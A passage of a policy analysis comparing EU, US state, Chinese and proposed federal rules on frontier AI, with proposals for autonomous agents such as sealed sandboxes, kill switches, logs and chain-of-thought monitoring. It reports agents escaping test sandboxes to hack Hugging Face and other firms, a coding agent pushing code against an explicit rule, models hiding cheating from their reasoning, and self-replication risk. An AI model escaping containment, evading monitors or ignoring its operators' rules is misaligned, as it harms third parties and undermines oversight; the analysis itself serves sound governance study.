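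In the framework, the developer explains how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. It defines tiers of risk in measurable terms, usually capabilities, and sets out the safeguards for each tier. The developer chooses the tiers itself, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives an unredacted copy of the framework. Under the Code, the developer should also run quick, often automated tests during development at points fixed in advance, such as a given amount of training compute.

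California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for their frontier models, but it has no notification duty. The framework must cover the ten subjects listed in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), including capability thresholds, the security of unreleased weights and incident response. The statute doesn't prescribe any threshold or safeguard, but developers must follow their own frameworks. A company therefore risks a penalty if it skips a test it promised to run, but it can largely avoid that risk by promising only to "consider" testing. Publication should limit this problem because customers, journalists and rivals can compare the frameworks.

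Illinois comes closest to requiring developers to get permission. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, according to the text from the Illinois General Assembly. This is only a form of registration, because the statement has to give the company's name, offices, main owners and contact people but doesn't have to describe the model. A developer operating without one can be penalized up to $1,000 a day. New York will also require disclosure statements, renewed every two years, according to MultiState. Both states will charge large developers for the cost of running the scheme.

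### Use inside the company

American state laws are clearer than EU law about models that a company uses only internally. California requires a developer's framework to explain how the developer reviews a model's risks before deciding to "use it extensively internally". The framework must also cover the risk that a model used internally circumvents oversight mechanisms. This is probably the most relevant duty in American law for an autonomous research agent, because it applies even if no customer ever uses the agent.

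The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes a similar quarterly duty in New York. The word "any" weakens California's requirement, because a company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. The company's own framework should ensure that it makes assessments, but the summaries are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how thorough the summaries are.

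Recital 97 of the EU AI Act exempts a model that its developer uses purely for internal processes, provided these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company could claim this exemption for an agent that tidies its internal documents, but would have more trouble claiming it for one that writes the code for a product on sale. A recital guides the interpretation of the Act but isn't a rule in itself, so there is room for argument on both sides.

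### At release

A Code signatory gives the AI Office a Model Report before placing the model on the market. According to ALLAI (2025), the report describes the model and how the developer assessed and reduced its systemic risks. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report. In some cases, the Code allows the developer to submit the full report a short time later if it submits an interim version.

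Every Model Report must address at least four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists self-replication, deception, resistance to goal changes and the autonomous creation of AI models as possible causes. Developers must also consider capabilities such as long-term planning and tool use when they identify risks.

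This gives autonomy a larger role in the EU's duties than in its definition of a covered model. A developer can't dismiss the risk of loss of control by saying its model is only a chatbot, because the Code covers what the model could do and what tools people might connect to it. The weakness is again that each developer decides how much risk is acceptable, so two developers could get the same result on a self-replication test and reach opposite decisions about release.

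The Code also requires evaluation by qualified outsiders. A developer may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer searched properly and found no suitable evaluator. The second exception is understandable while few organisations can do this work, but developers could easily overuse it.

In California, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. For a company like Birch's developer, this is a short report giving the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company. A large frontier developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The system cards that developers already publish with new models can satisfy this duty. Because a developer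 may publish the report and release the model at the same time, the public may have no chance to object before release.

### After release

Under the Code, a developer updates the Model Report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, with some exceptions. California requires developers to review their framework every year. If a developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't prohibit a developer from weakening the commitments in its framework, as long as it does so openly.

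Among the enacted state laws, only Illinois's requires an outside audit. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor gets the unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary.

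The audit checks whether the developer substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and internal use, and how good its internal controls are. The auditor does not have to decide whether the model is safe or whether the framework's thresholds are sensible, so a company could pass by faithfully following a poor framework. New York's bill originally required an audit too, but legislators removed the requirement before the law was final.

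Illinois also delays its requirement to have a framework until 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect. The delay matters little in practice, because any company the law covers will almost certainly already have a framework under California's law.

California forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees who warn the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. For this purpose the statute defines catastrophic risk by reference to foundation models in general, so a warning about a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP can qualify. That would include most of Anthropic's 2026 models if the company counts as a frontier developer, which seems likely. But these provisions protect only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees, such as an engineer who discovers a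 problem by chance, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### After an incident

The Code's reporting deadlines depend on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm, such as injury or major property damage. The signatory must then send an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

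In California, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Illinois and New York will allow 72 hours. The Illinois period starts when the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, while the New York period starts when the developer determines that one has occurred, so a company that investigates slowly may gain time there. California and Illinois also require developers to warn the appropriate authority within 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

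OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July. If the incident was reportable, the Code's five-day deadline was 25 July and California's 15-day deadline was 4 August. A 72-hour deadline would have been 23 July.

It was probably not reportable in California. The definition of a critical safety incident has four parts, and three of them require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after a loss of control, or the harm from a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, but it doesn't apply in a test designed to bring out that behaviour. Illinois uses the same wording, and so does New York, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* shows.

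This clause is the only one of the four that can require a report of a near miss, so it is the most useful for autonomous models. It fits the Hugging Face attack badly, though, because an agent that finds an open route to the internet hasn't necessarily deceived anyone. The models involved may also have been below California's threshold, as McCandlish suggests. The exception for tests probably wouldn't apply, because OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability. The Code's category of cybersecurity breaches fits the attack much better, because it includes cyberattacks and cases in which a model copies its own weights out of the company.

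State incident reports are exempt from public records laws. California's first anonymised summary is due by 1 January 2027, and Illinois's two years later.

### The main duties compared

The table lists the duties of the most strictly regulated developers. The New York duties start in January 2027, as do those in Illinois unless otherwise noted.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
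|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | High-impact capabilities (presumed above 10^25 FLOP) or designation | Above 10^26 FLOP, and revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California |
| Published safety framework | Under the Code, full text to the AI Office and a public summary if needed | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Evaluation | Required, including adversarial testing | As the developer's framework provides | As the developer's framework provides | As the developer's framework provides, from 2028 |
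| Outside audit | No general audit; the Code requires outside model evaluation, with exceptions | None required | None required | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Incident deadline | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

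For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, like Alder's owner, the maximum EU penalty is $1.2 billion. California's maximum is $1 million, or about 13 minutes of that revenue. Prosecutors could allege several violations, but bad publicity is more likely to be the main deterrent under the state laws.

Birch's developer, a start-up, must publish transparency reports and report incidents in California and Illinois. The penalty clauses in both laws apply only to large frontier developers, so it would not face a civil penalty under either clause for ignoring these duties. In the EU, the Commission could fine it up to €15 million, which is most of its annual revenue. The AI Act's other penalty rules cap fines for small companies at the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover, but Article 101, which covers general-purpose models, does not. The Commission must still keep the fine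 proportionate.

South Korea imposes duties similar to the EU's, but with far smaller penalties. Article 32 of its AI Basic Act requires developers of covered models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for handling incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The highest administrative fine in the Act is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000.

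### Enforcement by the Commission

EU duties for developers of these models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed many rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that the amendments did not delay the rules on general-purpose models.

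The Commission can demand documents and other information from a developer. If that isn't enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then request safeguards, restrict sales, or have the model withdrawn or recalled. The developer has a right to be heard before any fine, and it can avoid further action by offering commitments that the Commission makes binding.

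Read literally, Article 93 of the EU AI Act makes it easier for the Commission to restrict or withdraw a model than to request safeguards against a systemic risk. The Commission may request safeguards only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". For restricting or withdrawing a model, the article requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate" and does not mention an evaluation. A court would probably still expect strong evidence, because EU authorities have to act proportionately.

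Staffing may limit the Commission more than its legal powers do. The unit responsible for evaluations has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). METR spent six days at OpenAI on a single incident. The Commission can call on its Scientific Panel and hire other experts, but it has to supervise many developers at once.

The first cases may come soon. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* described questions from the Commission in October about how the two companies contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both, possibly this month.

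The Commission would have difficulty imposing a fine for the Hugging Face attack itself, because the attack took place in July, before Article 101 applied, and EU law generally forbids retroactive penalties. It would have a stronger case for fining failures that continued after 2 August, such as inadequate containment or an incomplete report.

### Does the research exemption protect tests?

Some lawyers think the Commission has no case, according to The Next Web. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models before they reach the market or enter service. This exemption, together with the exclusion of research models from the Act's definitions, seems to cover an unreleased model in an internal test.

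The best argument against reading the exemption to cover everything before release comes from Article 55, which requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development". The duty to notify the Commission can also arise during training. Both provisions would have little effect if the exemption reached that far. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models also support reading the duties broadly, since they treat a model's life as starting with its main pretraining run.

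A defender of the exemption could answer that the duties apply only to models that eventually reach the market. A developer would then have to show at release that it had managed the risks of development properly. This reading gives each provision some purpose and fits the wording of Article 2(8) well. It would also leave OpenAI's research model outside the Act.

The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents both ended up on the real internet, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. That definition fits a planned trial better than an escape or a configuration mistake. The Commission could argue that a test with an open internet connection takes place in real conditions whatever the tester believed, but it would have to stretch the definition.

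The Commission's position is stronger on models that were already on sale. Stan reports that OpenAI's flagship model, Sol, was among those that escaped their sandboxes. The exemption covers only activity before a model reaches the market, so it wouldn't apply to tests of a model that EU customers could already use. Article 55 also requires developers to secure their released models and the infrastructure around them. A company whose agents escaped may have to explain why its products' weights were safe on the same network.

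*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) says the Commission's new powers include evaluating models before release. Article 92 doesn't mention evaluation before release, and the exemption could be an obstacle if a developer resisted it. Signatories to the Code have promised to manage risks throughout a model's life, but a voluntary promise can't widen the Act's scope.

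If the broad reading of the exemption prevails, a developer could keep its most capable model in "research" indefinitely, provided it did not put the model into service. Article 2(8) would still require the research to comply with other EU law, including data protection rules, and the victims of an attack could still sue.

### China

China also regulates internal research lightly, but its rules on release are stricter than the EU's. Its main rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, have applied since August 2023 to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. They set no compute threshold, so the provider of a small chatbot can have the same duties as the provider of a frontier model.

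In China, a company whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, officials test the model before the public can use it, so the process works much like licensing. A technical document published in February 2024 by the country's cybersecurity standards committee sets the criteria for passing. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. When the model is tested on a random sample of 1,000 of these questions, at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. It must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it shouldn't answer.

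The 31 risks mostly concern content, such as political subversion, discrimination, privacy violations and false information. A model could pass these tests and still be very good at breaking into computers. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, discusses AI escaping human control, but it is guidance that imposes no duties on developers. Chinese law has the strongest control before public release, but the required tests cover few of the risks that worry people about autonomous models.

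### Federal practice in the United States

The United States has no federal statute on frontier models in force, but the government has intervened in individual releases. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which some developers share models with the government before release for national security and cybersecurity assessment, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) says this early access lasts up to 30 days and notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

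On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. According to a Lawfare analysis, the result is a licensing system in practice.

Export controls are an imprecise tool for this purpose. They normally restrict who may receive a technology abroad, but can also apply when a company shares it with a foreign national in the United States. An online service with millions of users can't easily check everyone's nationality, so withdrawing a model for everyone may be the safest way to comply. For a large developer, almost three weeks without its best products would cost far more than California's maximum penalty for a violation.

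The arrangement lets the government act within days and stop a release, which no state law allows. But developers can't tell in advance which capabilities will lead to a withdrawal, and the voluntary scheme is hard to refuse because the government can also impose export controls. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework, so outsiders have no good way to judge whether the government bases its decisions on evidence of danger.

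Congress has considered a more predictable system of outside checks. Under the June discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, a large frontier developer would have had to hire a federally licensed verifier within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The verifier would have checked compliance, as in Illinois, and also judged whether the developer's safeguards were adequate against catastrophic risk. Federal officials could have ordered extra audits after a serious incident or a substantial change to a model. Verifiers might have had to revise their findings if a model showed unexpected capabilities.

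The six-month interval would suit frontier models better than a yearly audit. If time horizons double every four months, the best models' horizons grow eightfold in a year but just under threefold in six months.

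## What extra requirements could apply to models that act autonomously?

Most duties now in force are the same whether a frontier model answers questions or runs a company's servers. For models that act without approval, legislators, developers and advocacy groups have proposed further requirements ranging from sealed test environments to a ban on the most autonomous agents.

### Secure test environments

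An agent that escapes a test can harm people who never agreed to take part. This has happened in other cases besides those at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI that began the debate. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May and that Google's Gemini broke out of another company's test environment and hacked several firms.

A law could require developers to block internet access with equipment the agent can't reach, and to check the block before each test by trying to contact an outside address. That check would probably have exposed the open connection in Anthropic's tests. It would not have been enough at OpenAI, where agents found a way around the isolation. Developers therefore also need something like an alarm that halts the test when unexpected traffic leaves the sandbox. If the block and the alarm each fail in one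 test out of 100, and the failures are independent, both fail in one out of 10,000. A mistake that affects both would make them more likely to fail together, which is a good reason to have someone other than the builder inspect the environment.

Sealing a test makes it less realistic, so testers may underestimate what a model can do. Copies of real websites solve part of the problem, and a test that needs the internet could connect to a short list of addresses. These measures cost money, but the duty could apply only when a developer tests a covered model's hacking ability or removes its safeguards, so a student's experiment with a small model would be exempt.

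### Evaluation before internal use

AISI's leaders warned the British prime minister on 30 November that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them, according to Inc. Russia (2026). An evaluation at release comes too late to catch problems that arise during those months.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls on Congress to require developers to assess a new frontier model's risks earlier, when they start training it and again when they start using it internally. Government agencies, or organisations licensed by them, would also test the model, and independent evaluators would work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei had already called in June for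 mandatory testing for four dangers, including loss of control and automated research.

Suppose Alder's owner trains a successor. Outside evaluators could first test it on an isolated cluster, with its safeguards off, to see whether it can escape or evade monitoring. A small group of staff might use it next, and it would get passwords to the company's main systems only after that. Developers often keep training a model after they start using it, so access to those systems would be a clearer legal trigger than the end of training.

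It is uncertain how much such tests reveal. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every situation and that models may recognise a test. In one OpenAI study, models that often tried to work out what a test was looking for obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. But models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often one will misbehave.

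In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports outside evaluation but worries that developers could game their risk reports. He notes that Anthropic already has one safety document for Californian law and another for its own policy. He also finds that laboratories have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators who run their own tests depend less on the company's reports but still need access, so a law would have to penalise developers that refuse it and evaluators that leak what they learn.

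### Human approval and a way to stop

A human should approve actions that are hard to undo before an agent takes them. A regulator could list these actions: payments above a set sum, deleting data that has no backup, publishing software, obtaining new passwords, renting computers, launching further agents and changing the agent's own monitoring.

Separate software should hold the passwords a model needs and release them only after a person agrees, because telling the model to ask first is not enough. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* gives a first-hand account of a coding agent that twice sent code to a remote repository despite a rule against it in capital letters.

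If a person had to approve every action, approvals would remove much of the benefit of using an agent, as companies will object. But only actions on the list would need approval. If one in 100 of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack had been on it (the share is a guess), a reviewer would have faced about 39 requests a day. A more serious weakness is that an agent that steals a password never makes a request. No one seems to have measured how much harm approvals prevent in practice, so the evidence for this duty is weaker than the evidence for secure test environments.

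If an agent gets past these controls, its operator needs a way to stop it. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. It would require developers of advanced AI to be able to suspend or shut down their systems, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026) adds that developers would report incidents to the government and plan responses ranging from slowing a system to stopping it completely. The intermediate steps matter because a sudden shutdown could cause harm, for example in a hospital that relies on the model.

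A developer could show compliance by regularly stopping a group of running agents and timing how long it takes. At the pace of the Hugging Face attack, a one-hour delay would allow about 160 more actions. But a fast shutdown only helps once someone knows the agents need to be stopped, and OpenAI took nine days to link its agents to the intrusion.

California's vetoed SB 1047 would also have required a "full shutdown" capability, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The State of State AI Law* (2025). Supporters of open models feared that developers would have to recall copies they no longer controlled. The final text applied only to copies under the developer's control. This was fairer to developers but left the public with no way to stop copies outside their control.

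### Activity logs and identification

Anthropic found its own incidents only because it had kept records of its test runs.

A rule could require a log of every tool use and approval, with the time of each, in a file that the agent can't alter. Each agent could also carry a digital certificate naming its operator, so that the owner of a website under attack could contact the operator. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced a bill along these lines, the Stop Rogue AI Act, in September. WLRN reports that under the bill, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would write guidelines on how to track agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do.

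An escaped agent or a criminal's agent is unlikely to present a certificate. Number plates have the same flaw but are still useful, because a car without one attracts attention. Websites could give less access to automated visitors that don't identify themselves, although they would sometimes mistake a person using privacy software for an agent. Logs reduce privacy, because an agent that handles someone's email will record parts of it. The law should therefore limit who can read the logs and how long operators keep them.

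### Reasoning that overseers can read

Logs of actions alone may not show what an agent is trying to do. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor, often another AI model, can read this text and block an action before it causes harm.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Tomek Korbak, Yoshua Bengio and many others, describes monitoring a model's chain of thought as a promising but imperfect method that could easily be lost, and urges developers to consider how their design decisions affect it. For example, a model penalised in training for writing about cheating may learn to keep cheating without mentioning it in its reasoning.

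AISI, which tests frontier models before release, defines monitorability as how well overseers can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended (*Technical primer*, 2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

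A law could require developers to plant misbehaviour in tests, measure how much of it a monitor catches, and explain any fall in the detection rate since the previous model. For example, if a monitor caught 95 of 100 planted cases when it could read the model's reasoning and 70 when it couldn't, losing access to the reasoning would raise missed cases from five to 30.

Developers could object that a model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what it is doing, and that a rule protecting readable reasoning might lock them into today's designs. Both are reasonable arguments against banning other designs. They are weaker against a rule that lets developers give up readable reasoning once they show that another method catches as many problems. AISI plans to publish draft voluntary standards on monitoring within weeks, according to Inc. Russia, and these could give legislators some tested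 wording.

### Reports on automated AI research

When AI agents do AI research, they may introduce mistakes that affect the next generation of models. According to Inc. Russia's summary of AISI's letter, the average OpenAI researcher now directs agents whose daily output equals almost six eight-hour working days, up from about half a day at the start of the year. A researcher who spent the whole day checking that output would have about ten minutes for each hour's worth of work. These figures rely on OpenAI's own estimates.

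Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the federal government to collect such information regularly. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* adapts the reporting rules for companies listed on a stock exchange. Every quarter, developers would report how far they had automated their research. They would also report any material change within four business days of discovering it. They would have to include figures an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous work and the share of the resulting output that a human examined.

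Each report would also assess whether human oversight is meaningful. ARI's conditions include that people can intervene before an agent's work feeds into further research, have enough information to check its safety, and can assess each action properly given the volume and speed of the work. Judging by the OpenAI figures, the volume condition looks very hard to meet.

The duty would apply to companies that have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Because the reports concern a company's research as a whole, they would include research by its models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. ARI would keep most of the contents confidential, which addresses Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence. It also would not punish a company for a truthful report.

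Some researchers doubt that automated research is a special danger, but their doubt supports ARI's proposal, because the reports would help show whether automation is speeding research up or running into limits. Scientific American quotes one doubter, Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who accuses the big companies of jumping on a "hype train". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI cannot yet build its own successor unaided and that this outcome is not inevitable. The safety laboratory Apollo Research has also called for such reports, as Mowshowitz notes in *Being Against Handoverism*.

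### A wait before a model helps build the next

Unlike reporting requirements, Amodei's most unusual proposal would slow development by making a company wait before it uses a much stronger model to improve future ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it. This would give people time to study the new model before it influenced its successor. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version that exempts safety and security research.

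*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of how long the waiting period would delay later milestones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

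| Length of wait | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60–90 in Lifland) | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

The delays are this short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose a new model makes research 30% faster. In 60 days with the old model, the company does research that would have taken 46 days with the new one, so it loses about 14 days. This loss recurs with every generation and adds up to about four months after nine. Lifland's medians are very uncertain, and the two analyses are not independent because they share a model.

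Lifland also generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. Amodei would apply it only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could then release five upgrades of 8% each and avoid the wait every time, even though the last model would be 47% better than the original (1.08^5). The law could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait.

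Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the company's 14-day wait, and that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work. This is a strong objection to a voluntary promise, but a statute could answer much of it by giving evaluators access to the computing logs. Evaluators would still have to decide many borderline cases. For example, work that makes a model follow instructions better can make it both safer and more useful for research.

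Lifland welcomes the wait but thinks many years of slowdown are necessary, and favours pausing AI research as soon as possible while seeking an agreement with China. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. ChinaTalk finds that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it, since Chinese laboratories would have less new American work to follow. This weakens the objection to a wait of a few months, but provides little evidence about a pause of many years.

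### How much power should the state have?

A government could merely receive information about autonomous models, or it could forbid their use until an official agrees.

| Degree of power | What the government can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Receive information about models, research or incidents | ARI's quarterly reports |
| Mandatory testing without a veto | Test a model, but not block it because of a bad result | The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act |
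| Power to block | Stop a model by order or through a court | The FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft bill, ARI's emergency orders |
| Licensing | Forbid a model until an official approves it | China's assessments of public services, in practice |

Notification requires little of developers and lets them decide how to respond, so it works only if publicity, lawsuits or the company's own caution lead to action. A regulator that receives a report of a dangerous model under such a law may have no power to act on it.

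Mandatory testing gives the government its own evidence. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed in 2025 that the Department of Energy test models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that before releasing a model, developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that cooperated would meet these conditions even if its model did badly in the tests. Officials who found a serious danger would have to persuade the company or use another law, as the Commerce Department did in June when it used export controls against Anthropic.

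People who agree that the state should be able to stop a model disagree about whether an official or a judge should decide. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would instead require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge in Washington. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, there would have to be a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. An independent evaluator that found such a danger would have 72 hours to report it, and no other federal agency could halt a model on its own.

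These conditions would be hard to meet in time. Before the Hugging Face attack, officials could hardly have proved that a billion-dollar loss was imminent. At that attack's pace, agents could take almost 12,000 actions in 72 hours, about two-thirds of the campaign's total.

Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. The department acted in June without asking a judge, which supports this reading. Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, suspects that Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement against everyone. The same article quotes a milder judgement from Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher who finds the bill reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Bullock sees one good argument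 for limiting the shutdown power, which is that a president could use it to punish an AI company he disliked.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the plan in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said it aimed to let the department, backed by an independent evaluator's assessment, ask a court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. Anthropic has promised to revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). In an essay six weeks after the leak, Amodei went further than the draft and called for a government power to block internal training and use as well as releases, under a defined administrative process.

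ARI's blueprint balances speed against protection from abuse by letting a named senior official issue an emergency order that takes effect immediately and lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. A president could still misuse the power for three days, or somewhat longer while the court deliberates, but that risk seems smaller than the risk of leaving a dangerous agent running while lawyers prepare a case.

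Under licensing, a model can't run until the regulator approves it, so the regulator doesn't have to hurry to stop a dangerous model that is already running. But the regulator must decide what is safe enough, and experts haven't agreed on a standard. Licensing would also delay harmless models. If the regulator can assess one model a month and developers submit two a month, the queue grows by 12 models a year.

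ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* describes the June interventions as a de facto licensing scheme and calls for clear rules instead. Its own blueprint still comes close to licensing when a safeguard's adequacy is disputed, because the developer would have to stop until it settled the dispute. Amodei's last principle also resembles a licence for the strongest models. Authorities could stop the training or use of a model that reached a set level of capability without matching safety and security, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Licensing is easiest to justify for these models, because a regulator would have few to assess and a mistake could do great harm.

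### Objections from industry and from advocates of regulating uses

David Sacks calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that powerful companies shape the rules to keep competitors out. He argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, but the many small custom models that businesses now use could not support them (Axios, reposted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg*, 2026).

The strength of this objection depends on who has to comply. If the duties cost $10 million a year, they would take up 2% of revenue at a company that brings in $500 million, but half of revenue at Birch's developer. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's June framework applies to a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. Most start-ups and businesses with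 custom models would be exempt. The exemption carries a risk because, as safety advocates point out, people can download smaller models and remove their safeguards.

Other critics want the law to regulate how people use AI and leave development to the companies. AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026) finds this approach in several American measures from around June. One of them, the draft Great American AI Act, would have barred states for three years from regulating how models are developed, but not how they are used. Regulating use works well for many harms. A health regulator knows better than a model's developer what can go wrong when an agent manages prescriptions, and rules on approval and logs naturally fall on whoever runs the agent. But the Hugging Face attack happened during development, before there was a product to use, so rules on use would not have prevented it.

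### Should some autonomy be illegal?

Self-replication is one of the most commonly proposed red lines, both nationally and in the international campaigns. An agent that copies itself onto computers its operator doesn't control could survive every shutdown method described above. If every copy made one more each day, a single agent would become 512 in nine days, which is how long OpenAI took to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face.

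A law could prohibit either a model's ability to copy itself or the act of doing so. Prohibiting the ability would be very hard to enforce, because tests can't prove that a model lacks it and better tools might supply it later. It could also outlaw most open-weight models, since any competent coding agent can easily copy a downloadable file. A ban on the act is more workable, but companies routinely start thousands of copies of a model to serve customers, so the offence would have to be building, instructing or knowingly allowing an agent to run copies of itself either without permission from the computers' owners or where its operator can't stop the copies. A developer whose agent did this by accident would then have broken the rules on secure testing, but not this ban.

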